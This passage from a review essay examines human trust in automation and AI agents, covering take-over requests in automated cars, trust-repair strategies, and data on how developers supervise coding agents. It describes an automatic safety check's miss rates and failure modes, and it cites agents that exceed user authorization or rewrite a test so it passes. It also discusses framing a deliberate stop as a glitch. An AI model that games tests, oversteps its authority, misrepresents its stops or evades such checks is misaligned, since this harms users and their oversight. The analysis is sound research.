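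If the pattern holds for stops, an agent that refuses the final step of a long job may leave a worse impression than one that refuses the same step at the start. An early refusal would also give the user time to make other arrangements.

### When a car hands back control

Automated cars provide some of the closest evidence on stops. A conditionally automated car drives itself on roads it can handle and prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. This *take-over request* is part of the design, whereas a malfunction is an unexpected error in conditions the car should have been able to handle.

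In one simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove itself along a motorway, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each event. All of them received two take-over requests. Between the two, 16 also experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The last column shows trust after the car had overtaken once more without trouble.

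| Event | Before | Just after | After another overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request, all drivers | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Same point in the drive, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second request, drivers who had a malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Second request, drivers who had none | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |

Drivers lost some trust after the first take-over request, even though the car had worked as designed. They lost more than twice as much after the malfunction, but their trust recovered quickly both times. Part of the larger drop may have come from a longer questionnaire at that point, because trust also dipped slightly among drivers who had no malfunction.

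Trust did not recover after the second take-over request. Drivers may have accepted one request as an exception but taken two as a sign that the car often needed help. The longer questionnaire that came with the final ratings may also have affected the results, and other driving research has found no lasting loss of trust from such requests. If repeated requests do reduce trust, an agent's tenth permission prompt may do more harm than its first, even if each prompt is equally justified.

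A further experiment with 47 drivers left out the take-over requests and tested the effect of preparing drivers for a malfunction. Some drivers were told beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. After a malfunction in the main drive, their trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among unprepared drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Telling drivers about the weakness did not significantly reduce their initial trust.

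This suggests that advance information can lead people to see a stop as confirming what they already know rather than as a new failure. But the groups had only 11 or 12 drivers each, and the researchers tested the change in trust within each group, not the difference between groups. The prepared drivers also had both an explanation and practice. Practice alone probably wasn't enough, because drivers in the earlier experiment had seen a malfunction during practice, without an explanation, and still lost trust when another occurred.

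The charity could likewise learn during setup that its agent won't search for private addresses. A refusal would then not surprise the bookkeeper, who would have less reason to doubt the agent's other work.

These experiments don't fully separate a justified handover from a fault. The car's malfunction also ended in a stop, so drivers never experienced an unannounced error. They may also have been unable to tell whether a take-over request was necessary. In a clearer test, the car would make the same request on two otherwise similar drives, once before visible roadworks and once on an empty road where it could have continued. If trust fell equally on both drives, drivers would be reacting to being interrupted, whereas if it fell only on the empty road, they would be judging whether the request was warranted.

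### Do losses outweigh gains?

Researchers commonly hold that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that automation failures affect trust much more than successes do. Some models now assume this. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) recommends its model partly because the equations can be chosen so that trust responds unevenly to good and bad performance. When a model assumes this unevenness, a good fit is only weak evidence that people give failures extra weight.

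A large drop in trust after a failure doesn't prove that users weigh failures more heavily than successes. Suppose a bookkeeper's trust in an agent is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and she gives successes and failures equal weight. A failure would lower her trust to 0.73, while a success would raise it only to 0.82. She already expects the agent to succeed, so a success changes her trust little. With equal weights, failures move trust more than successes whenever trust is above one half, so reliable agents will seem to lose trust faster than they gain it.

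Evidence that people really overweight failures has to come from the weights themselves. The most direct evidence here is Guo and Yang's finding that the weight for failures (*w*ᶠ) was greater than the weight for successes (*w*ˢ) for most participants. But these estimates depend on how people use the rating scale. Suppose someone knows that a drone is right 80% of the time and consistently rates it 6 out of 10, which to her means "fairly good". Fitting the model to her ratings will give failures about 2.7 times the weight of successes, although she may have counted both accurately.

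Work on algorithm aversion also suggests that people judge machines harshly after errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to stake money on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues also later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. People may therefore start with high expectations of a machine and lower them too far after seeing it err, rather than disliking machines in general.

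Failures probably lower trust more than successes raise it when the failures are severe or misleading. Bets recovered slowly after five confident errors, and ratings were low after a severe mislabelling. But minor errors did not harm trust in Freel and colleagues' experiment, and drivers regained their trust after one more overtaking manoeuvre. A single ratio of trust lost to trust gained is therefore unlikely to hold for all errors, and even less likely to hold for stops, which some users may not see as losses.

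### From one session to several months

Most of these results come from very short periods of use. The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average and the image experiment about 14. The sessions with drones and cars lasted an hour or slightly more, and even Lee and Moray's participants spent only three days with their plant. "Slow recovery" in the betting game means trust had not returned within a few minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and longer gaps between uses might weaken feelings of trust or mistrust.

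The two kinds of model also make very different predictions about long use. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has got 950 of 1,000 jobs right, and an update then lowers its accuracy from 95% to 60%. If she keeps a lifelong tally, as in Guo and Yang's model, and gives successes and failures equal weight, her trust will stay above her threshold of 87% for almost 300 more jobs, and the agent will get about 120 of those wrong. If her trust instead has the inertia used in the earlier example of Lee and Moray's model, it will fall after the first few errors.

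A user with a long memory is less likely to lose trust in a good agent over one unlucky error, but is also slower to lose trust in an agent that has become worse. Guo and Yang's model assumes that ability stays constant, which was true of their drones but is unlikely to be true of an agent whose developers update it. A user of such an agent should give recent results more weight than old ones, so some of what looks like recency bias in a short experiment may be sensible over a year of use.

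After months of needless questions, a bookkeeper may not notice that an update has made the agent ask only when it is unsure. One-session experiments can show how people react the first few times an agent stops, and whether an explanation or advance notice softens that reaction. To learn whether the reaction lasts, researchers need to follow the same users through updates and record what they check as well as how they rate the agent.

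## Explanations, cues and repair after an error or a stop

Suppose the charity's agent converts a batch of foreign donations at last year's exchange rates, and the bookkeeper finds out. The agent can apologize, explain what happened, promise to do better or say nothing. *Trust repair* is anything an agent says or does to restore trust after an error or an unwelcome stop. *Trust dampening* is deliberately lowering trust that is too high, for example by telling a new user that the agent often makes mistakes with currencies.

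A persuasive apology can lead users to rely too much on an unreliable agent, while needless modesty can make them waste time checking a reliable one. Every method should therefore be judged by whether it raises trust only where trust is deserved.

### When a successful repair does harm

After finding the error, the bookkeeper plans to check her next 100 conversions, which would take 200 minutes at 2 minutes each. The agent then apologizes and says it has corrected the rates, so she checks nothing. She loses 15 minutes to each wrong conversion. If the agent did correct the rates and only 2 conversions are wrong, she loses 30 minutes, 170 fewer than checking would have taken. If it corrected only the dollar rate and 40 conversions are wrong, she loses 600 minutes, 400 more than checking would have taken.

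If she can't tell the two cases apart, believing such apologies saves time only when more than 70% of them are true. She would do better with an agent that listed the rate and date it had used for each currency. She could look those up in a few minutes and stop checking only if they were right.

Most experiments on repair measure how far trust recovers, so they would count both apologies as successes.

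### Accumulated goodwill

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (De Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of how trust changes over months or years of working together. Its central idea is *relationship equity*, a store of goodwill that grows with each positive act and shrinks with each negative one. This goodwill affects how people interpret later events, so a team with plenty of it can tolerate a mistake, while even a small mistake may upset a team with none. Relationship equity includes jokes, apologies and other social behaviour, whereas Guo and Yang's running totals count only successes and failures at the task.

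The theory also covers how a machine could actively manage trust. Before acting, the machine predicts whether the result will fall short of its partner's expectations and, if so, warns the partner. The theory classifies the outcomes as in signal detection. After a hit, when the warning proves correct, the machine can refer back to it. After a miss, when the result falls short without a warning, the machine needs to repair trust. Too many false alarms may lower trust that the machine deserves. Unusually good results can also lead the partner to trust the machine too much, so De Visser and colleagues recommend that it dampen trust after a lucky guess.

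The theory predicts that partners with little goodwill will rely on more formal agreements, such as having to ask permission before the next step. If so, a bookkeeper who has had a bad month with her agent may require it to ask permission more often, and if most of these requests are needless, they could reduce her goodwill further.

De Visser and colleagues took much of this from research on couples and human teams, and offer it as propositions for others to test. But users can feel goodwill toward an agent for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They may forgive a friendly agent's errors when those errors should have led them to check it more.

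In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) proposed that person and machine keep adapting to each other. Designers usually try either to make the machine easier to understand or to have it measure the person. De Visser and colleagues propose doing both continuously, so that each side can correct misunderstandings as they arise.

In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, participants supervised four simulated drones. Each drone's software identified targets in images, and participants could look at an image before accepting the software's answer. Either all four drones were always right, or one of them was right only 70% of the time. Participants who received no information about accuracy checked about equally often in both cases. Those who received it checked the faulty drone more than the other drones, and when one was faulty, they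 made more accurate decisions than participants without the information.

By the test above, the information worked, but not completely. Compared with informed participants whose drones were all perfect, those with one faulty drone still checked the three perfect ones more often and trusted them less.

### Apology, denial, explanation and promise

Most research on repair compares four things a robot can say. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) summarizes how each is supposed to work. The examples are from the charity.

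| Strategy | Supposed effect | After the currency error |
|---|---|---|
| Apology: expresses regret | Encourages forgiveness | I'm sorry I used the wrong rates |
| Denial: rejects blame, often shifting it elsewhere | Misinforms the user | Your bank's file was to blame |
| Explanation: gives the reason | Informs the user | I used a table from last year |
| Promise: commits to doing better | Encourages the user to forget the past | I'll use current rates next time |

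Of the four, the explanation helps the bookkeeper most in deciding what to check, because she can look for other jobs that used the old table. A true denial would also help, but it would be a correction rather than an attempt to misinform her. She can learn from a promise what to look for in the next batch, but not whether she will find it.

Studies differ on which repair strategies work. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that justifying a mistake, denying it and promising to improve all helped. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. In an experiment by Bai and Chen, explanations restored the most trust when the robot blamed outside circumstances and the least when it admitted a failure of integrity. Designers who chose explanations only for their effect on trust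 would therefore have their agents blame outside circumstances whenever possible.

*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair in an experiment where a robot repeatedly violated people's trust. For an office agent, compensation could mean redoing the conversions and drafting corrections to send to the affected donors. Unlike an apology alone, this can change how much the bookkeeper should rely on the agent. If the agent's help cuts the time she loses to an undetected error from 15 minutes to 5, her threshold for relying on it without checking falls from 87% to 60%.

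### Repair after repeated errors

Esterwood built a simulated warehouse to study what happens when a robot keeps making mistakes. The robot picks ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant compares each box's serial number with the one on a screen. The team gains a point for each correct box it processes and loses one for each incorrect box. The participant can see the score and the time taken, and so can see how the robot's mistakes affect the team's performance.

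In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had a robot make three mistakes and respond with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan's School of Information. Apologies, explanations and promises all restored participants' belief that the robot meant well, and did about equally well overall, while denials did worst. No strategy fully restored participants' belief in the robot's ability or integrity.

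A robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is right 70% of the time. Someone who expected it to be right nearly always should think less of its ability afterwards, so a repair strategy that fully restored their earlier belief would have misled them. People still thought the robot meant well, which is more reasonable because picking the wrong box is weak evidence about its intentions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that repair fails when trust deserves to be restored. To study that, researchers would need to compare a robot that improves after its mistakes with one that doesn't, with both giving the same apology.

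Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, so they also couldn't tell whether the repairs worked after the first mistake and then wore off. *Having the Right Attitude*, their earlier experiment with 100 participants, measured trust after each of three mistakes. Esterwood reports that repairs significantly affected trust only after the second mistake. People's attitudes to robots influenced how well promises worked, but didn't significantly affect how well the other strategies did. With only about 25 people per strategy, the experiment could easily have missed an effect after the first or third mistake.

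*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used a simpler repair. This reaction is sensible because a broken promise is a reason to doubt both the robot's work and what it says about that work. If the charity's agent can't ensure that its next conversion will be right, it should promise something it can do, such as showing the rate it used.

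The combined evidence suggests that trying to repair trust with words has little effect. Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small, and Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). An average across studies may hide cases where repair works well, but designers have little reason to expect much from a stock apology, especially a repeated one.

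### Explaining a stop that was right

Most repair experiments begin with a mistake, but *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began with a justified refusal. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that helped with fires they couldn't put out alone. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was evacuating someone else. Half of the participants saw only "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups, the robot came back after 30 seconds.

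These are the average trust ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the immediate drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Without a reason, trust regained about half of what it had lost, presumably because the robot returned and worked normally. A designer who measured trust only right after a refusal would have missed most of the explanation's benefit.

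Some of the difference may come from tone, since "I'm busy" is curt and gives no hint that the robot will return. On a longer questionnaire, which participants filled in before and after the game, scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with a reason and 6.4 without one. These drops are nearly the same size, but Webb and colleagues treat them as support for explanations because only the larger one was statistically significant. Participants also couldn't verify the reason, because they never learned about the evacuation in any other way, so a false excuse would probably have restored just as much trust.

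People may respond differently to a machine's error than to its deliberate choice. In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, participants followed a human or robot partner through a simulated military mission and encountered a hazard. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, all aspects of trust recovered. If it explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, trust in its ability recovered, but trust in its goodwill and integrity did not. It made no difference whether the partner was human or robotic.

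A justified stop is a choice, so designers who see these results might be tempted to present it as an error. The charity's agent might win back more trust by apologizing for a glitch in its address search than by admitting that its rules forbid the search. The bookkeeper would then wait for a fix that isn't coming, or try the search again. But not every choice damages trust in a machine's integrity. Ratings of the firefighting robot's integrity rose when it gave its reason. The robot had put someone's safety ahead of the player's request, whereas the military partner had put speed ahead of its teammate's safety.

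When an agent was right to stop, it can reasonably express regret for the inconvenience, as in "sorry to interrupt". But de Visser and colleagues define an apology as including an admission of fault, which would mislead the user here. The question about the two Maria Jensens can be worth asking even if they turn out to be the same donor. If the agent then says it was wrong to ask, the bookkeeper may treat its next question as another mistake and answer without reading it.

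When an agent stops to ask the user a question, it should briefly say why, for example that two records had different email addresses. An apology is appropriate when the stop was a mistake, as when the agent repeats a question the user has already answered. The user should then be able to see that the agent has stopped asking that question.

### Cues that appear only when reliance looks wrong

An agent's constant reminders to be careful soon become easy to ignore. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) proposed prompting people only when their behaviour suggests that they trust a system too much or too little.

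One method compares the system's chance of doing a task correctly with the person's own. It infers over-trust if the person hands over a task she would do better herself, and under-trust if she does a task herself that the system would do better. A cue then prompts her to reconsider but leaves the decision to her.

In a test of the method, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could use its automatic inspection, which became less reliable in bad weather, or inspect the road themselves. The researchers tried four kinds of cue and found that simple cues significantly improved calibration when people were over-trusting the drone. This is close to the test for a good method, because the cue depends on whether the person's reliance is justified.

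In ordinary work, the hard part is knowing the two success rates. The researchers controlled the drone's reliability, but an office agent may use out-of-date exchange rates without detecting it, and may even prompt the bookkeeper to check less. A developer could estimate the success rates better by auditing a sample of the agent's past work.

The method also needs to account for the user's time. Suppose the bookkeeper would get 95% of donor records right and the agent gets 90%. A rule that compares only accuracy would classify any use of the agent as over-trust and trigger a cue. But given the time she usually loses to checks and errors, relying on the agent is worthwhile when its accuracy is above about 82%, so her reliance is sensible and the cue would be a false alarm.

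### Making people think first

A more intrusive approach interrupts people before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such interruptions, called *cognitive forcing functions*, with 199 participants. One made people decide for themselves before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. The study compared these with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

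Cognitive forcing, which gives people a reason to think about the problem first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chose designs by user satisfaction would probably have dropped the most effective ones. A low rating for an interruption may therefore reflect the effort it requires, even if that effort improves the user's decisions.

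People also dislike interruptions that don't help, so a low rating isn't evidence of a good design. In this experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the users most inclined to accept advice without thinking may gain the least. Deciding before seeing the agent's answer is also impractical for large jobs. The bookkeeper could judge one pair of donor records this way, but not a whole merge.

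An intervention should reduce over-reliance without making users reject too many correct answers. If it leads the bookkeeper to reject 5 more of the agent's 20 wrong answers but also 10 more of its 80 right ones, she may make more mistakes than before. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a similar problem with advice from language models. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images, then saw a model's advice and answered again. The researchers modified the advice in one of three ways, for example by adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain parts.

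The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This fits the earlier results on randomly placed hedges, which can make people warier without showing them which answers are wrong. In some settings, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

### Explanations that raise the wrong kind of reliance

Explanations of an agent's work could help users tell good results from bad, but they can also just make the agent more persuasive. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in plates of food with help from an agent whose explanations expressed honesty, transparency or fairness. The honest explanations described what the agent could do, the transparent ones described how it reached its decision, and the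 fair ones pointed out possible biases in its data or algorithms.

People's reported trust grew and recovered best with the honest explanations, but their trust matched the agent's performance more often when the agent pointed out possible biases. This may be because a possible bias gives people something specific to look for. A user who reads "My data contains few Asian dishes" knows which estimates to doubt, whereas "I'm not always right" applies equally to all of them.

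Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, ran two experiments with recommender systems (526 and 529 participants) and found that explanations and control over a system could both lead to over-trust. Control may have this effect because people feel responsible for results they have adjusted, even if their changes didn't improve them. Making the recommendations less reliable reduced over-trust by encouraging people to use their own judgement, but it also gave them worse recommendations. An agent could instead give new users a practice job with known errors, which would show them its weaknesses without harming real work.

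*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with answers from language models. In an experiment with 308 participants, explanations made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Sources and contradictions give a user something to check. If the charity's agent gives the exchange rate it used and links to the bank's page, the bookkeeper can see that the page is a year old. If it gives one rate in its explanation and uses another in the calculation, she can notice that too. Training a model to write smoother explanations could hide such contradictions without correcting the errors, so she would have less reason to check.

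## How people supervise coding agents over a session and over months

Logs from coding agents show how people supervise them over months and across hundreds of thousands of real sessions. Most experiments on trust last about an hour.

### Approving actions or watching the work

A developer can supervise a coding agent in two main ways. She can approve or reject each action before the agent takes it, or she can let the agent run and interrupt when she sees a problem.

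Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. If she approves each action, she may see twenty prompts, and she can reject a command that would delete her database before it runs. But each prompt covers only one step, and a bad solution can consist of twenty harmless steps. If she instead lets the agent run while she watches, she may notice after a few minutes that it is rewriting the test to make it pass, and tell it to fix the program. But she may not notice a command that deletes the database until after it has run.

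Many developers supervise agents in more than one way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task, 52% checked the result afterwards, and about half set limits in advance. About 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring at least some of the time. How closely people watched depended on the importance of the task, their deadlines and how reliable the agent had been.

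### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before acting unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

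Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users therefore let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

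Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to watching the agent. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This probably explains part of the increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose manual and automatic approval each have a fixed interruption rate, experience changes only the share of sessions using each, and both kinds of session have equally many turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the interruption rate would have to be 1% with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. A gap that large seems implausible. Anthropic suggests experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

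The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. One possibility is that people who keep using the agent differ from those who stop. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the article appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Others may have taken time to find the setting, or grown tired of prompts without trusting the agent more.

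Better models are another possible cause, because a user's 700th session may have run on a newer model than her first. Anthropic found that the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. It takes this steady growth as a sign that better models were not the only cause. But this evidence is about turn length, not approvals, and users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could still have produced gradual growth.

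Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users with well-calibrated trust should have intervened less if the agent had improved that much, but so would users who had stopped paying attention. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing the same people's tenth and three-hundredth sessions on similar tasks with the same model, and counting how often they intervened when the agent was going wrong and when it wasn't.

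Interruptions are also weak evidence of distrust, since a developer may stop an agent because it has already told her what she needed. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had already got enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Claude classified these reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the conversations.

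### Does the agent ask more often than users interrupt?

Accounts of the same Anthropic study give two versions of one finding. According to a list of findings that Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code asks for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. According to the body of Anthropic's article and The Decoder's account, it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Both can be true, but only the second bears on whether the agent asks more when it is less sure. Even then, Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

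Independent data suggest the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log publicly. The first release, in April 2026, contained almost 6,000 sessions from 205 code repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 1.4% of turns, while users interrupted in about 5%.

Some of the disagreement may come from how each study counts questions. Anthropic had Claude classify the reason for each stop, so a choice offered at the end of an ordinary reply could count. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a built-in tool for asking the user questions, which would miss questions in plain text. How often agents ask also depends on the kind of work. In a larger release from September, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user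 wanted it explained or tested. It is therefore still unclear whether agents stop themselves more often than users stop them.

Most corrections come after the agent has finished. In the April data, users followed 39% of turns with what Baumann and colleagues call pushback, meaning a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. Counting only interruptions would miss most of this supervision. The 39% is approximate, because a small language model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human judges on 79 of 100 test messages. It also counted a change of mind as pushback, even if the agent had done exactly what the user asked.

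The September data cover a longer period, in which the share of sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. Questions, interruptions and pushback stayed fairly stable. As a group, these developers let the agent write more of their code but corrected it about as often. But the number of repositories had grown to 707, so newcomers may hide changes among the developers who were there from the start.

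### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* occurs when users pay less attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, but said the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, 21% said they approved by default, and only 48% said they read requests carefully.

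People may overstate how careful they are, so an experiment is more informative than asking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working in a coding environment set up by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

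Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped on its own. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. People apparently also had trouble spotting the commands that got past the check, so a tired reviewer added very little as a second safeguard.

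The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect fatigue or a sensible lesson from 50 harmless prompts. Someone who had no idea how common dangerous commands were before seeing 50 safe ones could reasonably estimate about a 1 in 52 chance that the next one is dangerous. If reading a prompt takes 10 seconds and a bad command destroys ten hours of work, reading is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 in 3,600. Fifty safe prompts are therefore far too few to justify approving without looking, at least when that much work is at stake.

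The testers, however, were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. This could have made them more careless than developers on their own machines, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The sessions that reached 50 prompts may also have come from testers who clicked through prompts faster. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got that far, or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

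The company also sells both the agent and the check, and it published the result to explain a change to its product. It reports no measure of trust, so some testers may have approved the command while thinking poorly of the agent. It doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands either. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of prompts. If testers refused safe commands at that rate, they showed some discernment early on, when 17% refused the command, but almost none later, when 5% did.

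The study is still strong evidence that a permission prompt gives little protection by itself. An independent experiment by Yan, as summarised by Salerno and colleagues, also suggests this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each one, relying on an automated review, or writing rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer actions that overstepped the agent's task than either alternative did. People set most rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions.

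### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in an earlier account, and takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The experiment is stronger evidence for that conclusion than the approval rate is, because the right response to prompts, as with false alarms, depends on how many deserve a refusal.

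Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are for actions that the user should reject. A careful reader who judges every prompt correctly rejects those five and approves 99.5%. Someone who rejects 3% at random, without reading, approves 97% and will probably approve all five, so the careful reader has the higher approval rate. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which prompts the user should have rejected, as the researchers did in the experiment with the testers.

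The 97% approval rate also leaves out many decisions. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. If those rules mostly covered routine commands, the commands that still needed approval should have been riskier than average. The people who still saw prompts should also have been more careful than average if the most impatient users had switched them off. The approval rate can't show which effect was larger.

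Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which Anthropic contrasts with the 3% of prompts they reject. The difference suggests that people still read some of what they are shown. Developers know what they want built, so they can judge a plan more easily than an obscure command. Interruptions are also concentrated around plans in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agents' tool calls in the September release, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these users may have interrupted simply to reject the plan.

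But people also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or wants to add something, while a command to run the tests leaves little to discuss. A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people reject the right plans. In He and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

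Approval rates matter for design because some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions when to stop asking for approval. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from habit or a deadline. If a developer approved forty deletions without reading them, such a system would infer that she is happy with deletions and ask her about them less often, even though she had not checked them.

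### Replacing prompts with an automatic check

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use *auto mode* by default from 14 August. In this mode, a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. Administrators of company-wide plans would get notice before any such change. Users can still choose another mode.

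Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design as it stood before the August changes. An action goes through up to three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the checking model. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

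The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A separate model may also catch errors that the agent misses because of its own assumptions.

When the check blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which is supposed to find a safer way rather than get around the block. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

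In Anthropic's early tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real work by its staff, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 dangerous actions, in which agents had gone beyond what a user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

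Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, the share of artificial attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users chose their own mode and the systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each. If they flagged more sessions for trivial problems in auto mode, the rate of serious harm there would be lower even if the mode made no difference.

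Whether a user is safer therefore depends on what she did before. Users who had switched off all prompts gain a safeguard, as do those who approved prompts the way the testers did. For users who read every command, Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression". It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

### What users can learn when they see fewer stops

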